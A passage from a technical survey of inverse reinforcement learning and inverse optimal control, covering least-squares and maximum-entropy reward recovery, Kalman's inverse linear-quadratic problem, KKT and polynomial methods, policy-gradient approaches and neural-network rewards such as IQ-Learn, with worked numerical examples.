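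Their results also show that a linear reward with many weights loses much of the protection against overfitting that a short list of features provides. In nine test cities, maximum entropy with a small linear reward predicted 45% of car routes exactly, against 43% for a hand-designed combination of travel time and penalties. A much larger linear model, which could learn weights for individual road segments, reached 49%. In Nottingham, a model of this kind with 360 million parameters corrected a map error by adding a large reward to a segment that the map wrongly marked as private. But the larger model assigned far lower probabilities to the routes people took, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the small one.

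### A closed form by least squares

If the observer knows the action probabilities of a soft-optimal expert, no search is necessary. Substituting the linear reward into the formula from the previous section gives

$$w \cdot \phi(s,a) - \nu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s') = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

for every state and action. The unknowns are the $k$ weights and the $n$ values $\nu(s)$, and all of them enter linearly. These are $nm$ equations in $n+k$ unknowns, which a computer can solve by least squares in one step. If the equations have an exact solution, the weights reproduce the expert's policy. If they don't, no weights can, so the data can contradict the choice of features.

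Write $\Phi$ for the matrix with one row of features for each state-action pair, and $D$ for the matrix that turns $\nu$ into the shaping terms $\nu(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\nu(s')$. The weights are unique when the features are linearly independent and

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,D \;\; \Phi\,] = n + k.$$

This condition means that no combination of the features is a potential-shaping term. A constant reward is one such term, so if some combination of features is constant, the highest possible rank is $n+k-1$, and at that rank the reward is unique up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that for two experts with a shared linear reward, the corresponding ranks are $2n+k$ and $2n+k-1$, because the observer solves for both value functions and the weights together. Since the features add only $k$ columns, a short feature list can remove ambiguity that no number of experts could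 remove if the reward were a free table.

The two-state example has four equations and four unknowns when the features are being in B and switching. If the expert follows the 80% figures from the previous section at temperature 1, the weights are 2.77 on being in B and 0 on switching. If the expert instead stays in B with probability 0.9, no state-only reward fits, but the two features do, with weights of 3.30 on being in B and −0.41 on switching. In this example, two features are enough to fit any expert who gives every action a positive probability. In larger problems, the equations usually far outnumber the unknowns.

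Least squares avoids the forward problem, but like the other logarithmic formulas it is sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. Ordinary least squares weights all the equations equally, and weighting each one by the accuracy of its logarithm helps. Maximum entropy needs only $k$ averages from the data, and actions the expert never took cause no difficulty. Ziebart and colleagues note that the error bound for these averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. An observer with plenty of data on every state can therefore use least squares, while one with few runs has good reason to use maximum entropy, even though it requires solving the forward problem repeatedly.

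The two methods can also differ when the features are inadequate. If the feature for switching is left out for the expert who stays in B 90% of the time, maximum entropy returns a weight of 3.35 on being in B, and its model moves to or stays in B with probability 0.84 in both states. The model matches the expert's discounted time in B exactly but gets both of the expert's action probabilities wrong. This match guarantees equal performance if the true reward depends only on being in B, but the expert's behaviour rules out such a reward.

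### When no weights make the expert optimal

If the expert is assumed to be optimal, a linear reward turns Ng and Russell's condition into linear inequalities in the $k$ weights. If the expert makes mistakes, only trivial rewards may satisfy these inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) reports this problem for recorded runs in which the expert pursued one subgoal after another. A program that requires a single state-only reward to explain the whole of such a run is likely to return zero everywhere.

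One method divides the run where the subgoal changes and fits a separate reward to each part, imposing the inequalities only on the states visited in that part. The observer has to find the points of change some other way. Fitting each part remains a convex problem that standard software can solve. With a consistent expert on a 16 by 16 grid, the calculation took 1.65 seconds, and the best actions under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states.

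Zhu and colleagues also derive the penalty weight above which Ng and Russell's programme returns a zero reward, and they recommend a value just below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward. In the earlier three-state example, that weight is just under 3. This makes the choice of penalty reproducible, though it still does not come from the expert's behaviour.

The alternative is to keep one reward and accept some error. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015) study this for linear programmes in general, where someone chooses $x$ to minimise a cost $c \cdot x$ subject to inequalities $a_i \cdot x \ge b_i$. For any non-zero cost, an optimal choice lies on the boundary of the permitted region, so if the observed choice $x^0$ lies inside, only the zero cost makes it optimal, however close to the boundary it is. They therefore look for the smallest change to $x^0$ that would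 make it optimal for some non-zero cost.

The problem is not convex, because it multiplies the unknown cost by the unknown change, yet it has a closed form. The observer computes

$$\frac{a_i \cdot x^0 - b_i}{\|a_i\|}$$

for each inequality, with a norm that depends on how one measures the change, and picks the smallest. This is the distance to the nearest side of the region, and the inferred cost is the vector $a_i$ for that side, rescaled.

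The recovered cost can depend on how error is measured. In one example from Chan and colleagues, with four inequalities and an observed choice of (2.5, 3), ordinary distance gives the cost (0.4, −0.6). Measuring error relative to the optimal cost gives (−0.67, −0.33), which reverses the sign of the first entry. Chan and colleagues also propose a measure of fit, similar to the $R^2$ of regression, which compares the error at the chosen side with the average over all sides. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if every side fits equally badly. When error is measured by the cost itself, its value in this example is about 0.58, so the chosen side fits only moderately better than the others.

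The same reasoning applies to IRL, where the region is the polytope of achievable feature expectations. The expert with the 80% figures spends a discounted time of 0.8 in B and makes 1.12 discounted switches, which puts it inside the triangle from the start of this section. The nearest side joins the policy that stays in B to the policy that switches at every step, and its weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. The expert therefore appears to enjoy switching, although switching had zero weight when the same percentages were read as soft-optimal behaviour. The rule doesn't model random mistakes, so the extra switches they cause count as evidence of preference.

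Minimising the shortfall in this way always has this drawback. A side of a $k$-dimensional polytope has at least $k$ corners, each of which is a policy, so the chosen weights make several policies equally good.

The closed form is also less useful here than in Chan and colleagues' setting, because the observer has no list of the sides, and there can be exponentially many. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, the $2k$ linear programmes described earlier find the best answer without such a list. For ordinary distance, the problem is again not convex, and this method cannot be used.

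## Which continuous control problems can be inverted by formula or convex programme?

An aircraft's speed and pitch vary continuously, so nobody can list its states, and formulas with one entry per state no longer apply. The inverse problem can still be easy if the dynamics and the reward have a simple enough form. Rudolf Kalman studied the classic case in a 1964 paper on when a linear control system is optimal. Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control. They minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

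### Kalman's problem with one variable

In a linear-quadratic problem, the state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, the control $u$ is a list of $m$ numbers, and

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad \text{total cost} = \sum_t \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big).$$

$Q$ penalises distance from zero and $R$ penalises effort. $Q$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $x^\top Qx$ is never negative, and $R$ must be positive definite, so that any effort is penalised. The best policy is linear, $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is called the feedback gain. Adding random disturbances with mean zero does not change the best gain. Discounting by $\gamma$ has the same effect on the gain as multiplying $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt\gamma$, so the formulas below leave discounting out.

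With one state variable and one control, the dynamics are $x' = ax + bu$ and the cost is $qx^2 + ru^2$. The lowest total cost from $x$ has the form $Px^2$. The best control minimises $ru^2 + P(ax+bu)^2$, which gives $K = abP/(r + b^2P)$. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives the Riccati equation,

$$P = q + a^2P - \frac{a^2b^2P^2}{r + b^2P}.$$

The forward problem is to solve this equation for $P$. In the inverse problem, the observer already knows $K$, and therefore also $c = a - bK$, the factor that multiplies the state at each step. The condition for the best control becomes $rK = bPc$, and the Riccati equation simplifies to $q = P(1-ac)$. Eliminating $P$ gives

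$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K(1-ac)}{bc}.$$

For $a = b = 1$ and $K = 0.618$, the factor $c$ is 0.382 and the formula gives $q/r = 1$. The forward calculation confirms this. With $q = r = 1$, the Riccati equation reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P = 1.618$ and $K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618$. The observer learns only the ratio, because doubling both $q$ and $r$ leaves $K$ unchanged.

Now suppose the expert uses $K = 1.5$. Each step multiplies the state by −0.5, so the controller is stable. But the formula gives $q/r = -4.5$, and no cost with $q \ge 0$ and $r > 0$ makes this gain optimal, because the expert overshoots zero. From $x = 1$, it applies −1.5 and lands at −0.5. Applying −0.5 would have taken it to +0.5, where the future cost is the same, using a control input a third as large. For $a = b = 1$, every gain between 0 and 2 is stable, but only those below 1 are optimal for some cost of this form.

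This restriction exists only because the cost has no term that multiplies $x$ by $u$. With such a term allowed, the quadratic cost $(u + Kx)^2$ fits every gain $K$, including 1.5, because it is never negative and is zero exactly when $u$ follows the expert's rule. This cost is the continuous version of the imitation reward, and allowing it would make Kalman's question trivial.

### Many variables and matrix inequalities

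With more variables, the two scalar equations become matrix equations. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, showed how to solve them by computer, and Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, state the programme. With the sign convention used here, it is to find symmetric matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$ such that

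$$Q + A^\top P(A-BK) = P, \qquad RK = B^\top P(A-BK), \qquad P \succeq 0,\; Q \succeq 0,\; R \succ 0.$$

The symbols $\succeq 0$ and $\succ 0$ mean positive semidefinite and positive definite. Since $A$, $B$ and $K$ are known, both equations are linear in the unknowns. The other conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite or definite. Semidefinite programming extends linear programming to such constraints, and standard methods reach any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. If the programme has no solution, $K$ is not optimal for any cost of this form.

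If the problem has a solution, it usually has many. With ten state variables and four controls, $P$ has 55 free entries and $R$ has 10, while the equation for $RK$ imposes 40 conditions. $Q$ then follows from $P$. This leaves at least 25 free numbers, only one of which is the overall scale. The inequalities limit the range of these numbers but do not determine them, unless the true cost lies on the boundary of the set they allow.

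An example from Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, shows where this freedom comes from. One can read its two variables as the position $y$ and velocity $v$ of a cart, with $y' = y + v$ and $v' = v + u$. The expert's cost is $y^2 + u^2$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the cost

$$y^2 + \alpha(2yv + v^2) + u^2$$

produces the same gain. Since $2yv + v^2 = y'^2 - y^2$, the new cost just moves a share $\alpha$ of the penalty on position from the present step to the next one.

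This is potential shaping with a quadratic potential $x^\top \Delta P\,x$. Zhang and Ringh's condition $B^\top \Delta P = 0$ means the control cannot affect the potential one step ahead, so the added term depends only on the state. Such potentials have $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$ free entries when the controls act independently, which accounts for 21 of the 25 numbers above. If there are as many independent controls as state variables and $R$ is known, no such potential exists and $Q$ is unique. The ambiguity matters if the observer wants to reuse the cost function for a cart whose position the agent can control directly.

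### Deadlines and replanning

A finite horizon can remove the ambiguity, because the shaping terms no longer cancel completely and leave a term $\alpha y_N^2$ at the last step $N$, which the expert can influence. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that when $Q$ is the only unknown and $N \ge n+2$, the expert's behaviour at every step determines $Q$ uniquely. But if the observer must also infer a separate cost on the final state, that cost can absorb the extra term, and the ambiguity returns.

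Similar results hold in continuous time, where the gain $K(t)$ changes as the deadline approaches. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a linear matrix inequality that has a solution exactly when some quadratic cost fits. It also explicitly describes all the costs that fit. When none fits, a quadratic programme finds the best approximation. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) recovers the control cost $R$ first, then $Q$ and the final cost, and treats cases separately according to which of these matrices the observer already knows.

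Many real controllers hide the effect of the deadline by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, carrying out only the first action and then planning again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies when the first actions of these receding-horizon controllers are enough to identify the cost, when further observations add information, and when an inferred cost predicts actions in new states. In the basic case, the first action is always the same linear function of the state, so observing it in $n$ independent states determines the whole gain. The observer can then predict every later action without knowing the cost.

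Inferring the cost also requires knowing how far ahead the expert plans. With $a = b = 1$, an expert who looks one step ahead minimises $ru^2 + q(x+u)^2$ and uses the gain $q/(q+r)$. A gain of 0.618 then implies $q/r = 1.618$, but the same gain implies $q/r = 1$ if the expert plans over an infinite horizon.

A changing gain can even reveal unknown dynamics. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, assume that the observer knows neither the dynamics nor the cost. The observer sees the controls and how the state moves under them, which gives $K(t)$ and $A_c(t) = A - BK(t)$. If the gain were constant, many pairs $A$ and $B$ would give the same $A_c$. If it varies, subtracting the time averages $\bar A_c$ and $\bar K$ eliminates $A$:

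$$A_c(t) - \bar A_c = -B\,\big(K(t) - \bar K\big).$$

Least squares gives $B$ explicitly, and $A = \bar A_c + B\bar K$. A semidefinite programme then finds $Q$ and $R$, and no step requires solving a forward problem.

Yu and Ni prove that the method recovers the true matrices, up to the scale of the cost, if the runs start from $n$ independent states, the gain varies enough, and the final cost is a known multiple of $Q$. They also require a computable condition that ensures no two costs give the same behaviour. Their error bounds worsen rapidly as any of these conditions comes close to failing. A longer run does not necessarily help, because the gain is often almost constant far from the deadline.

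### Noisy measurements of the gain

Even when the cost is unique, small errors in the estimated gain can produce much larger errors in the recovered cost. With $a = b = 1$, the scalar formula becomes $q/r = K^2/(1-K)$. A gain of 0.90 gives a ratio of 8.1, while 0.89 gives 7.2 and 0.91 gives 9.2. If the true gain is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.01, no cost fits the estimate.

Palan and colleagues avoid impossible estimates by fitting the gain and the cost together, subject to the equations and inequalities above. This joint problem is not convex because it multiplies the unknown $K$ by the unknown $P$ and $R$. It is convex in either the gain or the cost when the other is fixed, so their program alternates between the two, but it is not guaranteed to find the best answer. In simulations with four state variables and two controls, the fitted controllers always had finite cost, while ordinary regression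 on the same few demonstrations sometimes gave unstable controllers. Palan and colleagues point out that even recovering the true gain would not ensure recovering the true $Q$ and $R$.

Zhang and Ringh obtain a convex problem for an expert who acts with no deadline and whose control cost is known. Their method needs only noisy measurements of the state, and the size of the convex problem does not grow with the amount of data. As the data accumulate, the estimated gain converges to the true gain, even when, as with the cart, the estimated cost need not converge to the true cost. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) allows the state cost to be negative, as it would be for an agent trying to get away from a point, and lets the deadline vary randomly between runs. Under its assumptions the best control is still unique,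 so each candidate cost gives a definite prediction to compare with the data.

### Minimising the violation of optimality conditions

For costs that are not quadratic, there is usually no Riccati equation. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, use the general conditions for a minimum instead. Suppose that in circumstances $p$ the expert chooses $z$ to minimise $\sum_i w_i f_i(z,p)$, where the functions $f_i$ are known and convex, subject to convex constraints $g_j(z,p) \le 0$. A permitted choice is optimal, under mild conditions, exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda_j \ge 0$ with

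$$\sum_i w_i \nabla f_i(z,p) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j(z,p) = 0, \qquad \lambda_j\, g_j(z,p) = 0.$$

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They can be complicated equations in the forward problem, where $z$ is unknown, but in the inverse problem the observer has seen $z$, so they are linear in the weights and multipliers. The program minimises their total violation (the residual) over all observations, which is a convex problem. It has one unknown for each weight, plus one multiplier per constraint for each observation, so its size grows in proportion to the data.

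In one experiment, Keshavarz and colleagues imitated a receding-horizon controller with ten state variables and four limited controls. The immediate cost was known, and the program fitted a quadratic function for the future cost to 100 observations. It had 1,855 unknowns, with 55 for the quadratic function and 18 multipliers for each observation. The fitted controller had an average cost of 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original, and solved a smaller problem at each step. In another experiment, the program fitted a quadratic utility to simulated consumers whose true utility was built from square roots. Despite the wrong form, the fitted utility predicted their purchases with a relative error of 6%.

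Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the recovered objective is right. Setting every weight to zero always leaves a residual of zero, so Keshavarz and colleagues rule this out by fixing one weight at 1. But when the observations are noisy, the result can depend on which weight is fixed.

The expert who looks one step ahead has a gain of 0.5 when $q = r = 1$. Suppose the state is always 1 or −1, and the observer measures the control with a typical error of 0.25. The residual is $ru + q(x+u)$. Even with unlimited data, minimising its mean square gives $q/r = 0.6$ if $r$ is fixed at 1, and 1.67 if $q$ is fixed at 1. The error persists because the noise in $u$ also affects the coefficients of $q$ and $r$. Ordinary regression of $u$ on $x$ would recover the correct gain, and therefore the correct ratio. Zhang and Ringh cite a 2018 proof by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq that methods of this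 kind are not statistically consistent in general.

### Polynomial costs

If the dynamics or the cost are not convex, the KKT conditions may hold for a choice that is not optimal. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, use a condition that does guarantee optimality, a relaxed form of the Bellman equation in continuous time. The dynamics are $\dot x = f(x,u)$, the unknown cost rate is $l(x,u)$, and $v(x)$ is an unknown function that is zero at the target. In the case where the expert may take as long as it likes, the condition is

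$$l(x,u) + \nabla v(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all permitted } x \text{ and } u.$$

Adding this up along any path to the target shows that the path's total cost is at least the value of $v$ at its starting point. If the left-hand side adds up to at most $\epsilon$ along the expert's path, the expert is within $\epsilon$ of optimal. The condition is jointly linear in $l$ and $v$, so the observer can search for both at once without solving a forward problem.

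A computer can't check infinitely many inequalities one by one, so Pauwels and colleagues assume that $f$, $l$ and $v$ are polynomials and that polynomial inequalities describe the permitted region. They then require the left-hand side to be a sum of squares, as in $2x^2 - 2xu + u^2 = x^2 + (x-u)^2$, plus extra terms for the limits on $x$ and $u$. This form guarantees that the left-hand side is non-negative throughout the permitted region, and semidefinite programming can find it. The full programme minimises $\epsilon + \lambda\|l\|_1$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the average of the left-hand side over the data and $\|l\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of $l$. A normalisation excludes $l = 0$.

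The programme grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) gives the size of its matrix inequalities as roughly $\binom{d+k}{k}$, where $d$ is the number of variables and $k$ sets the degree. For $k = 5$, this is 252 with five variables and 53,130 with twenty. Problems with five variables and degree 10 were manageable at the time. For a fixed degree, the size is polynomial in the number of variables, but nobody knows in advance what degree will be enough.

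A small $\epsilon$ guarantees more than a small KKT residual, because it shows that the expert is nearly optimal for the recovered cost. The recovered cost may still not be the expert's own. Under the dynamics $\dot x = u$, the cost $-2xu$ is a pure shaping term, equal to the rate of change of $-x^2$, and it makes every expert optimal. The normalisation excludes such terms if the agent can move freely within some region. For any finite sample, though, it still allows a polynomial that is zero at each observed point and positive elsewhere, which fits the data perfectly. Pauwels and colleagues prove that, for a fixed polynomial degree, using $N$ random data points instead of complete paths adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ to $\epsilon$. This limits overfitting, but concerns only how close the expert is to optimal.

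In one test, the true cost even fits worse than false ones. An agent leaves the interval from −1 to 1 as fast as possible, so its cost rate is 1 and the true value function is $1 - |x|$. No polynomial matches the corner at zero, so the true cost leaves a noticeable error, while many wrong costs fit exactly. With the penalty $\lambda$ on the coefficients, the program still recovered the true cost.

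In four two-dimensional tests with 35 or 70 unknown coefficients, the program came close to the true cost for some values of $\lambda$ but did not recover it at all for $\lambda = 0$. The true costs had few non-zero coefficients, which suits this penalty. Pauwels and colleagues could also compare each answer with the true cost, but in practice an observer would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing that cost.

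Limits on the control can also make preferences impossible to recover exactly. Suppose an agent with $\dot x = u$ and $|u| \le 1$ incurs cost at the rate $1 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}u^2$ until it reaches zero, where $\alpha$ measures its dislike of speed. If it travels at speed 0.5, $\alpha$ must be 8, but any $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 is consistent with travelling at the maximum speed of 1.

### Setting the policy gradient to zero

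Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, need neither a model of the dynamics nor a polynomial form. They describe the expert's policy by $d$ adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the entries of a gain matrix. If the policy is optimal, a small change in $\theta$ can't improve it, so the gradient of its value is zero. With a linear reward made of $k$ features, the gradient is $Dw$, where each column of $D$ is the gradient of one feature's expected total. The programme is

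$$\min_w \|Dw\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Standard reinforcement learning methods estimate $D$ from the expert's recorded runs. If some weights make the gradient exactly zero, linear algebra finds them in about $k^2d + k^3$ steps. In a five-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with 1,000 runs, this took under two seconds, while a general iterative search took between 4 minutes and an hour.

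The problem is convex when the reward is linear in its parameters. Pirotta and Restelli state that it remains convex for any reward that is convex in its parameters, but this is not true in general. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with rewards $w^2$ and 1. The gradient is proportional to $w^2 - 1$, so its size is zero at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ but positive in between, which is impossible for a convex function.

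For linear-quadratic problems, the zero-gradient equations are the same as Kalman's without the inequalities. With ten state variables and four controls, there are 40 gain entries and 65 cost entries, so the same 25 numbers remain free. Without the inequalities, the gradient can also vanish at a maximum of the cost. For the expert with $K = 1.5$, this happens at $r = 1$ and $q = -4.5$. Starting from $x = 1$, the total cost is then −3 at the expert's gain, about −3.02 at a gain of 1.4 and about −3.03 at 1.6, so the expert does worse than nearby gains. If the weights can't be negative, the program sets $r = 0$, for which the best gain is 1. The gradient is then not zero, and Pirotta and Restelli warn that the weights are reliable only when the gradient is below a threshold that depends on the problem.

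In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) use second derivatives to distinguish maxima from minima. They construct features for all the rewards that make the gradient zero, then choose the reward that most penalises departures from the expert's policy.

The method also depends on how the observer describes the policy. If a random policy has a free parameter for the probability of every action in every state, the gradient vanishes only when all actions are equally good in every state the expert visits. Every policy that stays within those states is then optimal too, so the reward does not explain the expert's choices. The observer gets useful information by restricting the policy, for example to a linear rule plus a fixed amount of noise.

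Estimation errors are a further difficulty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any feature's gradient, and let $\rho$ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape spanned by the $k$ estimated gradients. Pirotta and Restelli prove that, if the true reward is linear in the features, the distance between the true and recovered weights is at most

$$\sqrt{2\Big(1 - \sqrt{1 - (\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Big)}.$$

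If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\rho$, the bound is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ equals $\rho$, the bound is $\sqrt2$, the largest possible distance between two permitted sets of weights, so it guarantees nothing. When the features' gradients point in nearly the same direction, $\rho$ is small, and even very accurate gradients may give the wrong weights.

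## What happens when the reward is a neural network?

The convex programmes described so far need a reward that is linear in its unknowns, whether these are feature weights or the entries of a cost matrix. Someone also has to choose the features or the functional form. A neural network removes most of the need for this choice, but the reward is no longer linear in its unknowns. The network passes a description of the state and action through layers of weighted sums, usually with a simple non-linear function after each layer, and its unknowns $\theta$ are the weights in all the layers.

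Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced guided cost learning in 2016. According to Rawat and Rust, it brought neural-network rewards to high-dimensional continuous problems. It saved time by improving the policy for only a few iterations after each change to the reward. It also reweighted its sampled runs to correct for the imperfect policy that produced them.

### How concavity fails

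The maximum-entropy objective is concave in the entries of a reward table and in the weights of a linear reward, but usually not in the weights of a neural network.

In the two-state example, let the reward for being in B be $uv$, a tiny network with one weight in each of two layers. The expert with the 80% figures requires $uv = 2.77$, so $u = v = 1.67$ and $u = v = -1.67$ both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at $u = v = 0$, the reward is zero and the model picks each action half the time, which lowers the average log-likelihood of a decision from −0.50 to −0.69. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends, so the log-likelihood isn't concave in $u$ and $v$.

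The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, because changing either $u$ or $v$ has no effect while the other is 0, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. Random starting weights avoid this point, but larger networks can have many other points where a search stops early.

Random transitions can cause a similar problem even if the reward is a free table, because with few recorded runs they make the log-likelihood of the expert's actions differ from the maximum-entropy objective. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) expresses the difference as a sum over transitions, in which each term is the value of the state that the expert reached minus the expected value of the next state. These terms make the log-likelihood non-concave in general, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that it is unclear whether it can be maximised efficiently.

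One compromise is to take a network already trained for another purpose, freeze all but its last layer, and learn only that layer's weights. The frozen part then supplies the features $\phi$, so the reward is again linear in the weights and the maximum-entropy objective is concave. The frozen features limit how good the learned reward can be.

### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave the first convergence rate for rewards that are non-linear in their parameters. They state the problem on two levels. The upper level chooses $\theta$ to maximise

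$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

and the lower level requires $\pi_\theta$ to be the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla r_\theta$ is just $\phi$, and this becomes the familiar difference between two feature expectations.

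An exact gradient would require solving the forward problem after every change to $\theta$. The algorithm instead alternates between small steps on the two levels:

1. Compute the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy proportional to the exponential of these values.
3. Sample one run from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Add up $\gamma^t \nabla r_\theta$ along each run, and move $\theta$ a short way in the direction of the expert's sum minus the policy's.

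The policy always lags behind the reward, so the gradient estimate is biased. The bias stays limited because each policy step shrinks the policy's error under a fixed reward by at least a constant factor, while the reward steps have length proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ rounds. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the reward changes smoothly with $\theta$ and that the influence of the starting state decays at a geometric rate.

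Under these conditions, the average squared length of the gradient is of order $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This guarantees only that the search approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and $u = v = 0$ is such a point in the example above. For a linear reward, Zeng and colleagues prove that the problem is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL and is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum.

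The method was tested on simulated robots with a single expert run. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 3,122, compared with 3,593 for the expert and 20 for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. In a harder test, the method learned a state-only reward from one four-legged robot, and that reward was then used to train a disabled version of the robot. The new policy scored 188, compared with 156 for the best earlier method. The learned reward was therefore still useful after the change, but the score was about 40% below the 320 achieved by training on the true reward.

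### What later guarantees assume

The convergence theorem assumes exact action values in step 1, while the experiments used a few steps of an approximate method. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence guarantee to approximate action values for one kind of network. One of its algorithms makes $k+2$ approximate updates of the action values in round $k$, or about $K^2/2$ updates over $K$ rounds. A faster version makes one update per round and uses different step sizes for the action values and the reward.

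They also prove convergence to a global optimum if the reward and the action values are two-layer networks with enough hidden units. In a very wide network, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, so the weights can stay close to their random starting values, where the network is almost linear in them. The bound on the number of steps needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. The optimum still only maximizes likelihood, and potential shaping produces other rewards with the same likelihood.

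Other recent guarantees also depend on strong conditions. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) ensures that the likelihood rises at every step if the program can compute the policy exactly, but the likelihood can still level off below its maximum. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses only recorded data and converges to a unique solution if each full round of updates brings any two sets of reward parameters closer together. That assumption excludes the $uv$ network because two different settings of its weights are equally good solutions.

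### Learning action values first

At temperature 1, the soft action values $Q$ determine both the policy, which is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')], \qquad V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, therefore search over $Q$ alone. Substituting both expressions into the maximum-entropy problem removes the inner search for a policy and leaves

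$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V_Q(s')\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big],$$

where the first average weights the expert's steps by their discount and $\varphi$ is a concave function that discourages extreme rewards. One choice is $\varphi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$.

The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, has few steps:

1. Start with a network for $Q$.
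2. Draw a batch of the expert's transitions, mixed half and half with the learner's own if it can act in the environment.
3. Take a gradient step on the objective.
4. If the actions are continuous, also update a separate policy network, because the sum in $V_Q$ becomes an integral that is hard to compute.
5. After training, read off the reward as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V_Q(s')$.

Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$ when $Q$ is a table of action values. Their proof requires that $\varphi$ never decrease, but the quadratic $\varphi$ meets this condition only for rewards below $2\alpha$. If $Q$ is a network, the objective need not be concave in the network's weights, for the same reason as before.

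The method imitates well. Given one demonstration on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, it scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular competitor, scored 233. But Zeng and colleagues later got 3,016 from GAIL on the same task, so the size of such gaps depends heavily on the implementation.

The evidence on whether IQ-Learn recovers accurate rewards is mixed. On Hopper, its recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But in Zeng and colleagues' test with the disabled robot, its reward led to a score of −1. A high correlation does not rule out such a failure, because it covers only the sampled states and is unaffected by errors in scale or an added constant. Garg and colleagues also warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in an environment with different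 dynamics.

### Classification, then regression

A more direct method could use the formula for a soft-optimal expert, with one network estimating the action probabilities and another solving the anchor equations. Arora and Doshi describe an older, related method, SCIRL, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions from feature expectations and uses the classifier's weights as the weights of a linear reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) does not require the reward to be linear.

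They fix the ambiguity with a reference policy $\mu$ whose average reward $g(s)$ in each state is known, such as one that always takes the anchor action. Their algorithm, GenPQR, then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a) \approx \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
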